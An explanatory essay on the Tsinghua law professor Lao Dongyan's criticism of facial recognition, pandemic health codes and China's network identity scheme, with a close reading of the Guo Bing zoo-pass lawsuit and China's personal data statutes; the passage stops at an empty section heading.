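# Lao Dongyan on algorithmic society, technological governance and the rule of law

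## Who is Lao Dongyan, and what are these writings?

Lao Dongyan (劳东燕, born 1974) is a professor of criminal law at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Since 2019 she has also been a leading critic, from inside China, of facial recognition and of technological governance more broadly. Technological governance is the use of data, sensors and software by a state or company to manage people, alongside legal rules or in place of them. Lao argues that companies and officials have gained a new kind of power over people faster than the law has limited it, and that this weakens the rule of law, which requires those who hold power to act under public rules, within limits, and to answer for breaches. She does not reject technology as such.

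### A criminal lawyer who studies risk

Lao earned her doctorate at Peking University in 2004 and did research in Germany, the United States and Japan, according to China Digital Times' short biography, *Lao Dongyan*. According to the University of Toronto's profile page, *Dongyan Lao*, she has written four books and more than 90 articles, 19 of them in China's four most authoritative law journals. She was vice president of the Haidian District Court in Beijing from October 2017 to September 2018, and from July 2020 to June 2021 she held a temporary post as vice director in a branch of the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the national prosecution office. She also helped draft several judicial interpretations, the general rules in which the Supreme People's Court and the Procuratorate tell lower courts and prosecutors how to apply a statute.

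Boing Boing's *Chinese law professor's social media denunciation of facial recognition* (2019), a blog post by an early foreign reader of one of Lao's essays, notes with surprise how strongly she expects the Chinese state to respect the rule of law and proportionality (the principle that a measure must suit its purpose, intrude as little as possible, and do no more harm than good). Her background probably explains this expectation, since she argues as an insider who holds the system to its own statutes. But she has also spoken out, and CCAS, an Indian research group that follows Chinese politics, counts her among the nearly 300 Tsinghua teachers and students who signed a letter in support of Xu Zhangrun, a Tsinghua professor suspended for criticising the Communist Party.

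Lao became known academically for her research on criminal law in a "risk society", the German sociologist Ulrich Beck's term for a society preoccupied with the dangers its own industry and science produce. Criminal law traditionally punishes people after they have done harm. A lawyer who studies risk has to ask how early the state may intervene when harm is only likely. Facial recognition raises the same question, since nobody can tell in advance who will suffer if a database is leaked or misused.

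Her other main theme is functionalism, the view that lawyers should interpret a criminal provision in light of its purpose, particularly whether it will deter people in general. Lao herself connects this to technology in a 2022 article, *“人脸识别第一案”判决的法理分析* ("A jurisprudential analysis of the judgment in the 'first facial recognition case'"). She argues that a judge in a new kind of case should imagine how everyone in a similar position will react to the ruling, and that this way of thinking is continuous with functional interpretation in criminal law. Her footnotes there cite four of her own criminal law articles from 2016 to 2020.

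There is also a simpler reason for a criminal lawyer to write about data. China's criminal law protected personal information before the country had a dedicated statute on it. In *侵犯公民个人信息罪的法益属性确证*, an article on the crime of infringing citizens' personal information, Ma (2021) recounts that the legislature created the offence for bodies such as state organs, banks, telecom firms and hospitals and their staff, and later extended it to everyone. The two amendments date from 2009 and 2015. The dedicated statute was still in draft when Ma wrote.

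### The texts and what has become of them

Lao said in an interview quoted by China Digital Times that she began to notice the spread of facial recognition in 2019, when a coffee machine at her school offered discounts to people who paid with their faces. A year later, when her residential compound in Beijing decided to install the technology, she objected in the residents' group chat, as Xinmei Shen reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

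What Lao has written and said about technology since then comes in very different forms. There is scholarship with footnotes, and there are essays on WeChat, the messaging app on which many Chinese writers keep what amounts to a blog. There are short posts on the microblog platform Weibo, as well as interviews, press columns and seminar talks. The main dated items from 2019 to 2023 are these:

- 31 October 2019: a WeChat essay of about 2,900 words against facial recognition in the Beijing subway. Jeffrey Ding, then a doctoral student at Oxford, translated it into English for his ChinAI newsletter, as The China Project's *Backlash against facial recognition in Beijing* (2019) reports. Reading the China Dream, a website that translates Chinese intellectuals, later published a second English version.
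- December 2020: the interview with the coffee machine, of which China Digital Times gives a line in English. (Lao also spoke to the Chinese magazine *People*; The World of Chinese quotes her estimate there that cameras get about 500 chances a day to capture a person's image.)
- Early 2022: the article on the first facial recognition lawsuit, which a customer brought against a wildlife park. It fills fifteen pages of the first 2022 issue of *Global Law Review* (环球法律评论), and the Chinese original survives in full, with an English abstract.
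- 29 January 2022: a long Weibo post on pandemic controls and surveillance, which disappeared within twenty minutes. CCAS preserves an English summary with some quoted passages.
- 23 and 25 May 2022: Weibo posts on big-data surveillance in Beijing. Censors deleted the first on the day it appeared, according to FORUM-ASIA's *China*, an entry in a human rights network's record of cases, which keeps some sentences in English.
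- October 2023: a warning about a Weibo policy that made influencers display their real names. Global Voices' *New policy requires Chinese influencers to display their personal information on Weibo* (2023) paraphrases it: exposure could carry online abuse into offline life and help scammers choose targets.

The Weibo record has another gap. In September 2022, a month before the Communist Party's 20th national congress, Lao's more than 400,000 followers found her entire account blank. In *Another China policy critic vanishes from social media ahead of party congress*, Chen could not establish how or why this happened, and Lao declined to comment. We therefore cannot conclude that censors were responsible, although they had deleted one of her posts in May.

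These losses affect how far each text can be relied on. The 2022 article is by far the best evidence for the legal argument, because the wording is Lao's own and she cites the provisions she relies on. In it she also sets out two ideas that organise much of her thinking. The first is risk allocation, the decision, made by law or by default, about who bears the harm a technology may cause and who keeps its gains. The second is technological neutrality, the claim that a technology is neither good nor bad in itself and that only its users can be blamed, which Lao calls a false proposition. Reading the China Dream presents the subway essay as a personal and professional opinion on WeChat, not a scholarly article, but readers can check the English wording by comparing two independent translations. The deleted posts of 2022 are the weakest evidence for exact phrasing, though they include some of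 her most direct writing on the Chinese state. They are reasonable evidence of what Lao objected to, but much less reliable for any point that depends on a single word.

### The phrase "algorithmic society"

Lao's 2022 article uses the term "information society" (信息社会) rather than "algorithmic society" (算法社会), which she did not coin. She mentions algorithms there only when quoting the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari on authority passing from humans to algorithms. Any account of her views on algorithmic society therefore relies on writings that are mostly about facial recognition and personal data.

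The phrase "algorithmic society" entered Chinese legal writing largely from American scholarship. Shen Weiwei observed in the first footnote of a 2019 article, *算法透明原则的迷思* ("The myth of the principle of algorithmic transparency"), that "algorithmic society", "algorithmic age" and "algorithmic world" were becoming common expressions in Chinese. Shen takes a scholarly definition from the American legal scholar Jack Balkin, who in 2017 described a society that uses algorithms, robots and artificial intelligence to make social and economic decisions.

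Shen's article uses the phrase mostly as background to a discussion of how to regulate algorithms that discriminate, fail or help companies collude. Many Chinese scholars had proposed that whoever designs or uses an algorithm should disclose it, including its source code. Shen thinks they overstate the case for disclosure. It can endanger national security or trade secrets, it lets people game the system (as happened with Google's early search rankings), and even an expert with a machine-learning system's code often cannot explain a particular result. Shen would rather hold people accountable after the fact and use disclosure to support that.

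Lao writes about the same systems as Shen, but she usually asks whether anyone should have collected the data in the first place, and who bears the consequences if something goes wrong. Shen asks what to do about the rule by which a machine decides. Their subjects overlap because face recognition systems use algorithms. A Chinese text on algorithmic harms, which the Washington research centre CSIS published in translation, lists biometric identification among the uses of algorithms, alongside credit, performance management and AI-assisted sentencing.

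Lao's arguments about risk allocation and neutrality concern technology in general, as she intends. Much of the rest of her reasoning depends on special features of biometric information, which is data drawn from the body, such as a face or fingerprint, that identifies a person and can hardly be changed. A camera can also capture a face without the person noticing. Those points would need further argument to apply to a credit score or the software that assigns orders to delivery riders.

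### The law Lao argues from

China's legislature, the National People's Congress, meets in full once a year, and its Standing Committee passes most laws between those sessions. Three statutes matter most for Lao's writing on data.

The Cybersecurity Law has been in force since June 2017 and is the only one of the three that already applied when Lao wrote the subway essay. Lao explains that Article 41 requires a network operator that collects personal data to observe legality, legitimacy and necessity, publish its rules, state the purpose, method and scope of collection, and obtain consent. Lao reads legality, legitimacy and necessity as separate requirements for a lawful basis, a proper purpose, and means no more intrusive than the purpose needs. The operator must also obtain informed consent, meaning that the person agrees freely after being told what will be done with their data and what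 the risks are.

The Civil Code followed in May 2020. Xu (2020), in *The Civil Code and the Private Law Protection of Personal Information*, counts its rules on personal information among its highlights. Chinese lawyers disagree about what the Code protects. Mei (2022), in *社会风险控制抑或个人权益保护* ("Controlling social risk or protecting individual interests"), describes personal information under the Code as a personality interest, which the law protects because of its connection to the person, not as property. Lao goes further, arguing that the Code, read together with consumer law and criminal law, gives people a full right. The difference matters in practice because a judge can much more easily weigh an interest than a right against a company's convenience.

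The third statute is the Personal Information Protection Law, which the Standing Committee passed on 20 August 2021 and which took effect on 1 November that year. Its text, *中华人民共和国个人信息保护法* (National People's Congress, 2021), defines personal information as any recorded information relating to an identified or identifiable person, except anonymised information. Article 5 repeats the three principles of the Cybersecurity Law and adds good faith. The duties fall on the "personal information processor", meaning whoever decides why and how personal data is collected and used. This "processor" corresponds to the "controller" in European data law. Wang points out in *个人信息保护法的亮点与适用*, a presentation on the law's main features, that the statute covers state bodies as well as companies, and that its private-law rules are special rules within the general framework of the Civil Code. The coverage of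 state bodies is important for Lao because her targets include subway authorities and city governments as well as businesses.

Mei distinguishes two ways of reading this statute, as protection for individuals or as a means of controlling risks to society, and wants to give more weight to social risk, partly so that information can flow more freely. Lao also considers social risk, but she sees it as a reason to put stricter duties on processors. Appealing to risk therefore doesn't settle much by itself, because the conclusion depends largely on whose risk one means.

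Chinese courts have a smaller formal role than courts in common-law countries. Their judgments do not bind later courts as precedent, and judges cannot strike down laws. The Supreme People's Court fills gaps in statutes mainly through judicial interpretations, including a 2021 interpretation on civil cases about facial recognition. When Lao wanted an official check on the subway plan in 2019, she asked the Standing Committee to review its legitimacy and consider legislation. She still expects a lot of judges. In the 2022 article, she calls individual cases "the cells of the rule of law" and argues that a court wastes a chance to update old law when it treats a hard case as a nuisance to get rid of.

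China has changed its rules since Lao's writings of 2019 to 2022. It issued measures specifically on facial recognition on 13 March 2025, effective 1 June, according to *What You Need to Know When Using Facial Recognition Technology in China?* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Bird & Bird. Under Article 4, as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, anyone who uses the technology to process facial information needs a specific purpose and "sufficient necessity", and must choose the method with the least impact on people's rights and interests. As written, this is close to the reading of legitimacy and necessity that Lao had urged on the courts three years earlier.

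## How does Lao think data-driven governance weakens individual rights?

Lao's basic claim is that whoever holds detailed data about people gains power over them, and that those people can neither see nor contest this power. She made this claim in the WeChat essay of 31 October 2019 and returned to it as similar tools spread to apartment gates, pandemic control and online accounts.

### The subway essay

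Two days before the essay, Zhan Minghui, director of the Beijing Rail Traffic Control Center, had announced that the subway would use facial recognition to sort passengers into groups at security checks. *Facial recognition tech to be applied at subways* (Xin, 2019) gives the official reason as transport efficiency. The queues were a real problem, and Hong Kong Free Press (2019) describes commuters arguing with staff at rush hour. The plan included a "passenger credit system" and a "white list" of people who would clear security faster. *Facial Recognition To Sort Beijing Subway Passengers for Screening* (Sixth Tone, 2019) reports that everyone else would face further screening.

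Lao's first reaction was "This is crazy", in a translation quoted by Asia Times (2019). She already had to show an ID card to enter her campus and collect her mail, and to scan her face at hotels. She asked where it would end. In the extracts on Boing Boing, she adds that subway staff first inspected bags, then bodies, and in a few years might want genes or fingerprints, and that public transport might eventually become a privilege for some members of society.

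That is a slippery slope argument, and by itself it isn't very strong, since a defender of the plan could accept face scans and still refuse genetic tests. Lao's main argument doesn't depend on it. As CCAS summarises and quotes the essay, it runs roughly as follows:

1. In China, the government also controls any personal data that a company or other institution controls.
2. Particular people run the government, so in practice a few of them control everyone's data, including biometric data.
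3. Those people "are obviously not God". They have selfish desires and weak points, and nobody outside can know how they will use the data or "manipulate our lives".
4. Careless storage may also let the data leak or let hackers take it, and criminals can then exploit it.

The argument depends mostly on its opening premise, which Lao presents in these passages as something her readers already know. In the version on China Digital Times, company control of data is "equivalent" to government control. The argument requires only that officials can get the data when they want it and that companies cannot refuse. "Equivalent" is too strong if it means that officials can see everything a company holds at any moment.

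Lao gives two reasons why data-driven governance weakens rights even if nobody has yet misused the data. The first is that she cannot estimate the risk. She was most frightened of abuse by public authorities, because her family could lose their property, reputation, jobs, freedom, health or lives. The second is that people should have a right to oppose any organisation's arbitrary access to their biometric data. In a passage quoted by Asia Times, she writes that the law protects privacy, property and freedom in order to give individuals "space for self-government". On this view, people lose something as soon as others can take their data without asking, whatever happens to it later.

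She also objected to how the authorities had gone about it. The China Project lists a lack of public consultation, secrecy about how the screening would work, the danger of discrimination, and thin evidence that the system would even save time. (Whether saving time could justify it is a matter of proportionality.)

Lao ends the essay by asking the Standing Committee for a "fundamental legitimacy review" of the plan and for legislation. This request is in some tension with her argument that the government in effect holds all the data, since she is asking one part of the state to restrain the others.

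### Six risks

The essay attributes much of the danger to the failings of the people in charge. Lao's 2022 article gives a more structural account, in which more honest officials would not solve the problem. Ordinary citizens are by far the weakest party, behind companies and the government. Companies profit from facial recognition, while the government gains control over society and manages it more efficiently. Companies and the government also develop and commission the technology, so nobody designs it with the public's interests fully in mind. This is part of why Lao rejects the idea that technology is neutral.

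In the same article, Lao criticises the courts in the wildlife park case for treating faces like any other personal information. She names six risks to society in a single sentence but gives no examples, so most of the examples below come from other writings and from press reports, chiefly *Losing Face* (Davies, 2021), a magazine feature on facial recognition in China.

- People become transparent to others. When Beijing linked its transport ticketing to the pandemic health code in 2022, Lao objected that the authorities could instantly see people's identities, whereabouts and social connections, according to Radio Free Asia's *Chinese censors delete post hitting out at mass, high-tech pandemic surveillance*.
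- Data leaks, or someone misuses it. In 2020 an estate agent in Nanning tricked around a dozen property owners into giving their facial data, sold their properties without their knowledge and pocketed 10 million yuan.
- Whoever holds the data can manipulate people. The subway's credit system would have given passengers a reason to do whatever raised their score.
- Companies and officials can discriminate. Some property developers hid the use of facial recognition in their showrooms, where it told them which visitors were first-time customers and so eligible for a discount. At one showroom the discount came to 300,000 yuan.
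- Victims have no effective remedy. The courts ordered the wildlife park to delete the customer's data but did not grant his request for a third party to witness the deletion. Nor can anyone replace a face once its data has leaked.
- Society turns into a panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching. Lao has pointed out that people have no way of knowing which of the cameras they pass every day can recognise a face.

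Of these risks, fraud and covert sorting of customers had already happened when Lao wrote. Manipulation and the panopticon are closer to predictions, and it would be hard to say what evidence would show that either had come about.

Many Chinese people also accept the trade-off. In a 2020 survey of 20,000 people that Davies cites, 60 percent felt that facial recognition was being abused, yet 65 percent thought its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. This seriously weakens the claim that the public doesn't want the technology, but it is less of a problem for Lao's claim about rights, because the showroom customers were given no choice.

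### The compound gate and the health code

In the 2020 dispute at her residential compound, Lao went beyond the residents' chat and sent legal letters to the property management and the neighbourhood committee, according to the South China Morning Post's *Facial recognition data leaks are rampant in China*. China Digital Times credits her with leading a group of homeowners against compulsory scanning. She complained to Davies that property managers have "basically no incentive" to update their systems or protect the data. Even a well-meaning manager can leave a database open, since the residents bear the loss.

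Most residents lack the legal knowledge and resources that Lao had in the dispute, so they may find it harder to seek a remedy. A student in Beijing told Davies that her university installed face scanners in the dormitories without asking for consent or explaining how it would protect the data.

The pandemic then brought a much larger system. A health code was a coloured QR code on a person's phone. Green let the holder move about, yellow meant medium risk, and red meant high risk. Pekingnology's *State media leading backlash against local abuse of China's health codes* explains how the system worked. China requires people to register SIM cards under their own names, so mobile carriers' records show roughly who was where. If someone tested positive after visiting a supermarket, officials could trace the other visitors and change the colour of their codes. Later the government made shops and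 offices display their own codes, which every visitor had to scan. Most people opened their health codes inside WeChat or Alipay. The government system therefore relied on phone companies and private apps, which is good evidence for the weaker version of Lao's premise about company data.

Lao warned early on that health codes and facial recognition might become normal after the emergency. In a Weibo post of 29 January 2022, she argued that this was already happening. According to a summary by the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy (CCAS), she wrote that the Beijing subway had shelved its plan for facial recognition two years earlier because of public opposition, but that the technology was now quietly operating in five stations, with a full rollout expected soon. She added that housing compounds, shopping malls and schools were adopting it too, in the name of epidemic control. The figure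 of five stations comes from Lao alone, but an article published by China's Ministry of Commerce (2024) also describes exponential growth in the use of facial recognition during the pandemic, and continued growth since.

Much of the post was about people harmed by pandemic rules rather than by cameras, such as an old man who had a heart attack and lost his chance of treatment because he had to wait for a test result. Lao argued that officials could now justify anything "in the name of security or social stability". She also blamed citizens, including herself, for tolerating this, which she called "cynicism and cowardice".

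In May 2022 Lao wrote about the linking of the health code to transport tickets. Officials had promised to use the data only for disease control. Lao replied that a promise was not enough, because without legislation the victims of a leak or theft would have no way to seek redress, and the authorities could keep using the code to limit movement indefinitely. "I'm human, not a zoo animal," she wrote. She tagged the accounts of the Supreme People's Court and the national prosecution office.

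### Red codes in Zhengzhou

Events in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, soon tested this independently of Lao. Several regional banks in Henan had frozen deposits worth tens of billions of yuan, and customers were travelling to the city to demand their money. Pekingnology quotes *Sixth Tone*'s report that at least 12 depositors found their codes turning red when they scanned in at railway stations and hotels. A red code kept them off public transport and out of the banks. Infection risk does not easily explain reports, noted by the state-run *Global Times*, that other people making the same trip had no such trouble and that several depositors' codes turned red although they had not gone to Zhengzhou.

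The case strongly supports Lao's claim that the people who control data will use it to serve their own interests. It fits less well with her picture of a few people controlling everything. The health code was fragmented, probably city by city, and early in the pandemic some cities refused to recognise each other's codes. This may be worse for the individual, because a local official who can turn someone's code red is more likely than a distant ministry to have an unrelated dispute with that person.

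Lao was right that a promise is too weak, but the Zhengzhou case also complicates her remedy, because written rules may not be enough either unless someone independent enforces them. In February 2020 the national internet regulator had already told officials to keep the collection of personal data for disease prevention to a strict minimum, and national standards covered health code information. These rules did not stop whoever changed the codes. The pushback came from the press, including state media. In a commentary, an offshoot of *People's Daily* asked what law allowed anyone to use health codes for other purposes.

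In the 2025 article *Rule by Algorithm*, Miao, a law professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, studies health codes and the social credit system, under which local governments and departments rate people and businesses and reward or penalise them based on the result. When a police officer or a court restricts someone's movement, that person can in principle seek review or appeal. Health codes, however, combined the rule and its enforcement in a single automated act, and users could not see why their code had changed colour. Laws formally remain in place under such systems but matter less. Miao argues that rulers find the systems attractive because they help control lower officials, monitor people in real time, and look like neutral science, whereas a travel ban would look political.

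Miao bases this argument on two cases and does not measure how often code has displaced law. Zhengzhou counts against Miao's claim that algorithms carry out the central leadership's intentions uniformly, without the discretion that lets local officials bend the law, because somebody there apparently manipulated the code. Miao's point about appeals still stands, and it goes beyond what Lao says. Lao assumes that better law could control these systems, whereas Miao doubts that the Chinese state still governs mainly through law.

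### The network identity scheme

On 26 July 2024 the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, published draft rules for a national network identity. A user registers in a government app with an ID card and a face scan, and receives a "web number" and a "web certificate" for signing in to other services.

Lao criticized the draft digital ID plan on Weibo. Biometric Update's *China censors online criticism of digital ID plan* reports that she compared it with the health apps and warned that it could be used to monitor people online and turn internet access into "a privilege that requires permission to enjoy". She had used nearly the same words about the subway in 2019. Government-aligned groups attacked her online, censors removed the post, and her account, which had 800,000 followers, was muted for 90 days.

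The authorities have a case for having the state verify people's identities. Chinese websites must already check users' real names, so many companies hold copies of people's identity details, and these leak. Davies reports that ID numbers were on sale online for as little as 0.1 yuan. If the state confirms a person's identity and tells the website only "yes" or "no", the website has less data to lose and fraudsters have less to steal. This should appeal to anyone who shares Lao's worry about careless property managers.

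The final rules, *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* ("Measures for the Administration of the National Network Identity Authentication Public Service"), took effect on 15 July 2025. They explicitly make use voluntary, and Article 4 lets people choose whether to apply for a number. Article 6 requires government departments and key industries to keep other lawful ways of proving identity, and Article 7 requires platforms to give equal service to users who verify themselves another way. Article 8 allows the central service to send a platform only the result of a check if the platform has no legal need to keep identity details.

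Where the law requires real names, though, users can choose how to be identified but cannot stay anonymous. In *China’s Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025), the human rights groups CHRD and ARTICLE 19 doubted that even this choice would last, since more than 80 apps had begun trials within days of the draft's release. Articles 6 and 7 of the final rules address this concern on paper, but in practice the choice depends on platforms keeping the alternatives as easy to use as the internet ID.

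The design does much less to limit concentrated control. Even if the government can already get whatever data companies hold, as Lao believes, a central identity service makes that data easier to use. Without one, an official who wants to follow someone across ten websites must obtain and match ten sets of records. CHRD and ARTICLE 19 add that revoking a single certificate could shut a person out of every participating platform, whereas someone banned from Weibo today can still post elsewhere. This could happen only if the certificate had replaced other ways of signing in, which the final rules forbid, so it is a warning about where the scheme could lead.

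The safeguards on the central service have two weak points. Article 9 bars it from using the data for anything but identity checks without the person's separate consent, except where "laws or administrative regulations" provide otherwise. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, so the executive can widen the exception without going to the legislature. Article 14 leaves enforcement to the Ministry of Public Security and the Cyberspace Administration. The ministry, which developed the app, would help police a system that is useful for its own investigations, which is very close to the situation Lao described in 2019.

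### Can law restrain a state that benefits?

Lao's record suggests that publicity has done at least as much as law to restrain data-driven governance. By her account, public opposition stopped the subway plan in 2019, and she mentions no court or Standing Committee ruling. In Zhengzhou, newspapers forced the authorities to act. Both outcomes depended on people being free to complain. In 2024 the ministries invited public comment on the identity scheme for a month, but censors silenced Lao before the month ended. Lingua Sinica, a newsletter on Chinese media, suggests that the consultation was largely for show, because a pilot app had been available for over a year and the police ministry had filed a related patent in 2016.

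Lao has called for new legislation since the subway essay, but such legislation can also work against her aims. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported in March on a draft cybercrime law that would give police and other authorities wider powers to cut off people's bank accounts and communication services, and to stop them leaving the country, without meaningful oversight or redress. The bill would consolidate many restrictions that already existed in Chinese law. It would meet Lao's demand that the state act under public rules, but people who lost access to their accounts would still have no independent body to appeal to.

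## What must a technology satisfy before efficiency can justify it?

Lao answers this question most fully in discussing a dispute over an annual zoo pass. She argues that faster entry counts in a technology's favour only if the operator also has a lawful basis, a proper purpose and no less intrusive way of achieving that purpose. A customer's consent helps establish only the lawful basis.

### The zoo pass

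In April 2019 Guo Bing, an associate professor of law, bought a two-person annual pass to Hangzhou Safari Park (also translated as Hangzhou Wildlife World). He gave the park his and his wife's names and ID numbers, and the park took their photographs and fingerprints. In July it texted pass holders about activating face recognition. In October it shut the fingerprint gates and told customers that anyone who had not registered a face could not enter normally. Guo sued on 28 October, asking the court to declare the compulsory fingerprint and face checks invalid, order the park to delete the data, and award compensation.

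Lao's article gives the price of the pass as 1,360 yuan when it sets out the facts and as 1,380 yuan later, a difference that doesn't affect her argument. The first figure is probably right, since CGTN's *Chinese court finds for plaintiff in first facial recognition lawsuit* (2020) also gives 1,360.

On 20 November 2020, the Fuyang District court awarded Guo 1,038 yuan (678 yuan for lost contractual benefit and 360 yuan for travel) and ordered the park to delete his facial data, including the photographs. According to China Justice Observer's *Guo Bing v Hangzhou Wildlife World*, the court reasoned that Chinese law lets businesses collect personal information but supervises how they handle it. The parties had agreed on fingerprints, so the park broke the contract when it switched to facial recognition on its own. Guo had never accepted the change, so the notices announcing it had no legal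 effect on him, and the court therefore refused to declare them invalid.

Both sides appealed. On 9 April 2021 the Hangzhou Intermediate court upheld these orders and also required the park to delete the fingerprints. Guo told CGTN (2021) that he was very disappointed and would apply for a retrial. The provincial high court refused his application.

Guo won most of what he wanted for himself but lost the part of his case that would have helped other customers. Xinmei Shen (2021) pointed out that the appeal court did not examine whether the park could keep turning away people who refused to have their faces scanned. Xinmin Evening News (2020) had already observed that the first judgment solved the problem for only one person.

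Lao traces this to how the courts classified the case. Guo had relied on consumer law and the Cybersecurity Law, which put duties on a business because it is the stronger party. The courts started from general civil and contract law, which treats the parties as equals, and did not apply the Cybersecurity Law at all. She does credit the courts for recognising a right to deletion and for taking care, as when the district court convened a panel of experts on that point.

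### What the three requirements demand

Both courts held that collecting fingerprints and facial data met the requirements of legality, legitimacy and necessity. The district court reasoned that biometrics identify pass holders and speed up entry. The appeal court added that they are accurate and convenient. According to Lao, neither court defined the three terms, and both relied mainly on the customers' consent.

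Her objection begins with the structure of the statutes. Article 41 of the Cybersecurity Law and Article 1035 of the Civil Code list the three principles alongside consent, as separate conditions. The Personal Information Protection Law puts the principles in Article 5, among its general provisions, and consent in the more detailed rules that start at Article 13. If consent were enough to satisfy the principles, they would add nothing to the consent requirement.

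Lao takes the content of these principles from Liu Quan, who wrote an article on them in the law journal *法学家* in 2021. Her three-part division follows Liu's. The purpose must be specific, clear and reasonable, and the means must neither do excessive harm nor leave the data under-protected. Liu regards legitimacy and necessity as the core of the law on handling personal information and as an expression of proportionality. So the general theory is largely Liu's, and Lao's contribution is to apply it to a real case and defend its independence from consent.

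Lao accepts that the park needs to verify that the person at the gate is the pass holder. A national standard on information security defines data as necessary only if the service cannot work without it. Staff could compare the visitor with an identity card, so the service can work without fingerprints or facial data. Lao adds that the risk of someone leaking or misusing the data is out of all proportion to the benefit of slightly faster and more accurate entry.

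These are two arguments with different weaknesses. Under the strict definition of necessity, biometrics are unnecessary if a person with a list could do the job, however slowly, so efficiency doesn't matter. Applied consistently, that definition would rule out face scanning at almost any gate, including at airports. The park could also reply that its service is to admit large crowds quickly while stopping people from lending out their passes. Whether biometrics are necessary then depends on how narrowly one describes the service.

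The second argument avoids this problem, but it depends on how much time the scanner saves and how likely a leak is, and Lao gives no figures for either. I think the argument still works for a zoo, where the benefit is a shorter queue and people can't change their faces after a leak. Without figures, it would be much harder to make for a border crossing.

The courts were also stricter than Lao's summary suggests, since both applied the principles to the photographs of Guo and his wife. The district court said, in a statement quoted by the South China Morning Post, that the photographs "exceeded the legally necessary requirements". The appeal court held that the park had violated the principle of legitimacy by planning to reuse them for face recognition, which went beyond its original purpose. But the district court found the photographs unnecessary because the parties had agreed on fingerprints,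 and neither court seriously asked whether a zoo needs biometrics at all.

### Consent and deletion

The courts found that Guo had consented to giving his fingerprints, because the park had displayed a prominent notice saying that buyers must provide them, and he had done so and used them to enter several times. Lao replies that going along with a demand is not informed consent. Article 41 requires certain disclosures, and the 2017 version of the national standard adds others, such as how long the operator will store the data, how well it can secure them and whether it will share them. For sensitive data, the standard calls for explicit and specific consent from someone who is fully informed. The park's notices fell short of this and contained no warning about risks.

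This part of her case was open to dispute under the law of 2019. The standard is only a recommendation, and Article 41 doesn't mention risks, so Lao has to argue that the standard spells out what the article already means. The Personal Information Protection Law has since largely settled the point in her favour. Its Article 30 normally requires anyone who handles sensitive data to explain why they need to handle it and how this affects the person's rights.

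The courts also thought that Guo had a free choice, because he could have bought single tickets. Lao answers that a single ticket at 220 yuan is no real alternative to a year of unlimited visits. (If that is the price for one adult, a couple would recover the cost of the pass on their fourth visit.) She also rejects the idea that the park gives passholders a discount in exchange for their biometric data. In her view, the park has to check identity because the pass belongs to a particular person, so any reliable proof of identity should be enough. She wants customers to be able to choose how they prove who they are.

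Article 16 of the Personal Information Protection Law also supports her argument. A business may not refuse service to someone who withholds consent unless it needs the data to provide the service. The dispute then returns to whether the data is necessary, which again suggests that consent alone is not enough.

Lao's complaint about deletion is more practical. Without the witness Guo had asked for, the park could decide whether and how to comply, and Guo could not check. Lao compares a deletion right that can't be checked to a cake drawn on paper.

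She is right about the problem, but a witness would probably help less than she implies. Someone who watches an employee delete a file cannot see the backups or any copies a supplier holds. An independent inspection of the park's systems would reveal more but cost much more. The 2021 statute widens the duty to delete, for instance to cases where a person withdraws consent, but doesn't provide for a witness. It requires processors to audit their own compliance regularly, which is of limited use to a customer who distrusts the processor.

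### How far should judges go?

Lao wanted the courts to use the case to develop the law. She points out that Chinese judges have done this in intellectual property, where they relied on general principles to protect domain names, unregistered trademarks and databases that lacked originality. She thinks judges in a new kind of case should look beyond the two parties to the public interest and work out where the law is heading.

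Following her own advice to imagine how others will react to a ruling, she predicts that customers will decide suing isn't worth it. She expects companies to carry on as before, because few people will sue, and those who win will get their data deleted and a little money. An award of 1,038 yuan after almost eighteen months of litigation makes this plausible. But she has no evidence of what customers or companies did afterwards, and at least one person was not deterred. Gu Cheng, a Tianjin resident, sued a property management company over his personal information, lost, and appealed in 2022.

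The obvious objection is that judges who develop the law while deciding a case undermine legality, because they hold the defendant to a rule that did not exist when it acted. This should matter especially to a criminal lawyer, since criminal law forbids punishment without a prior statute. Lao replies that every interpretation is partly creative, and that there is room for creative interpretation even in criminal law. But the article she cites for the intellectual property cases is Cui Guobin's critique of judge-made law, and she mentions such criticism without answering it.

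Lao doesn't blame judges for being cautious when the direction of the law is unclear, but she thinks it was clear here because the legislature had published a draft of the Personal Information Protection Law in October 2020, before either judgment. I don't find this very convincing, since a draft isn't binding and the park had acted in 2019.

Lao could give a better reply: most of her criticisms require no new law. The Cybersecurity Law already contained the three principles, the consent requirement and a right to deletion. A court could have applied Article 41 and ruled against the park on grounds of necessity.

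It is less clear that courts are the best place to do this. In his article on the 2021 statute, Mei argues that regulators should remain the main enforcers, because heavy fines deter companies and private suits achieve little in practice. He also reports a concern that judges would end up doing the regulators' work if people could generally bring claims over personal information as a personality right. Lao's account of incentives partly supports Mei, because if hardly any customers sue, a regulator can reach far more companies than even a very well-reasoned judgment can.

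### Three classes of technology

Towards the end of the article, Lao moves from the zoo to new technologies in general. She sorts them by the type and size of the risk they create and by whether the harm is reversible.

| How the law should treat it | Features | Lao's example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ban | Nobody can estimate the risk, the harm is hard to reverse, and moral condemnation is nearly unanimous | Implanting gene-edited or cloned embryos, which is a crime in China |
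| Ban in principle, with exceptions | Large benefits, but unpredictable risks to values such as freedom, human rights and democracy | Facial recognition |
| Permission, subject to compliance rules | Benefits exceed risks, the risks are fairly controllable, and no group suffers an unfair disadvantage | Self-driving cars |

Efficiency plays a different role in each class. It is an ordinary argument for self-driving cars, but it does not count in favour of implanting an edited embryo. For facial recognition, it must overcome a presumption against use. This fits Lao's view of the zoo's use of facial recognition, which offered little except convenience.

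Lao presents the scheme as describing how the law treats technologies, but for facial recognition it is closer to a proposal. Her example of a ban in principle is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and she says only that societies which value freedom and democracy "may" take this approach. China's 2021 statute allows biometric data to be handled where there is a specific purpose, sufficient necessity and strict protection. One can read that as a ban with exceptions, but much depends on how broadly officials and judges interpret "necessity".

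Another problem is that Lao classifies whole technologies, while the risks often depend on how they are used. Even in her clearest example, the provision she cites criminalizes implanting the embryo, not all gene editing. Similarly, using facial recognition to unlock one's own phone is very different from using it to scan every passenger in a subway station. Her test of purpose and necessity can distinguish these uses, so it seems more useful than her three classes for deciding actual cases.

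### Data flows and the weighing of rights

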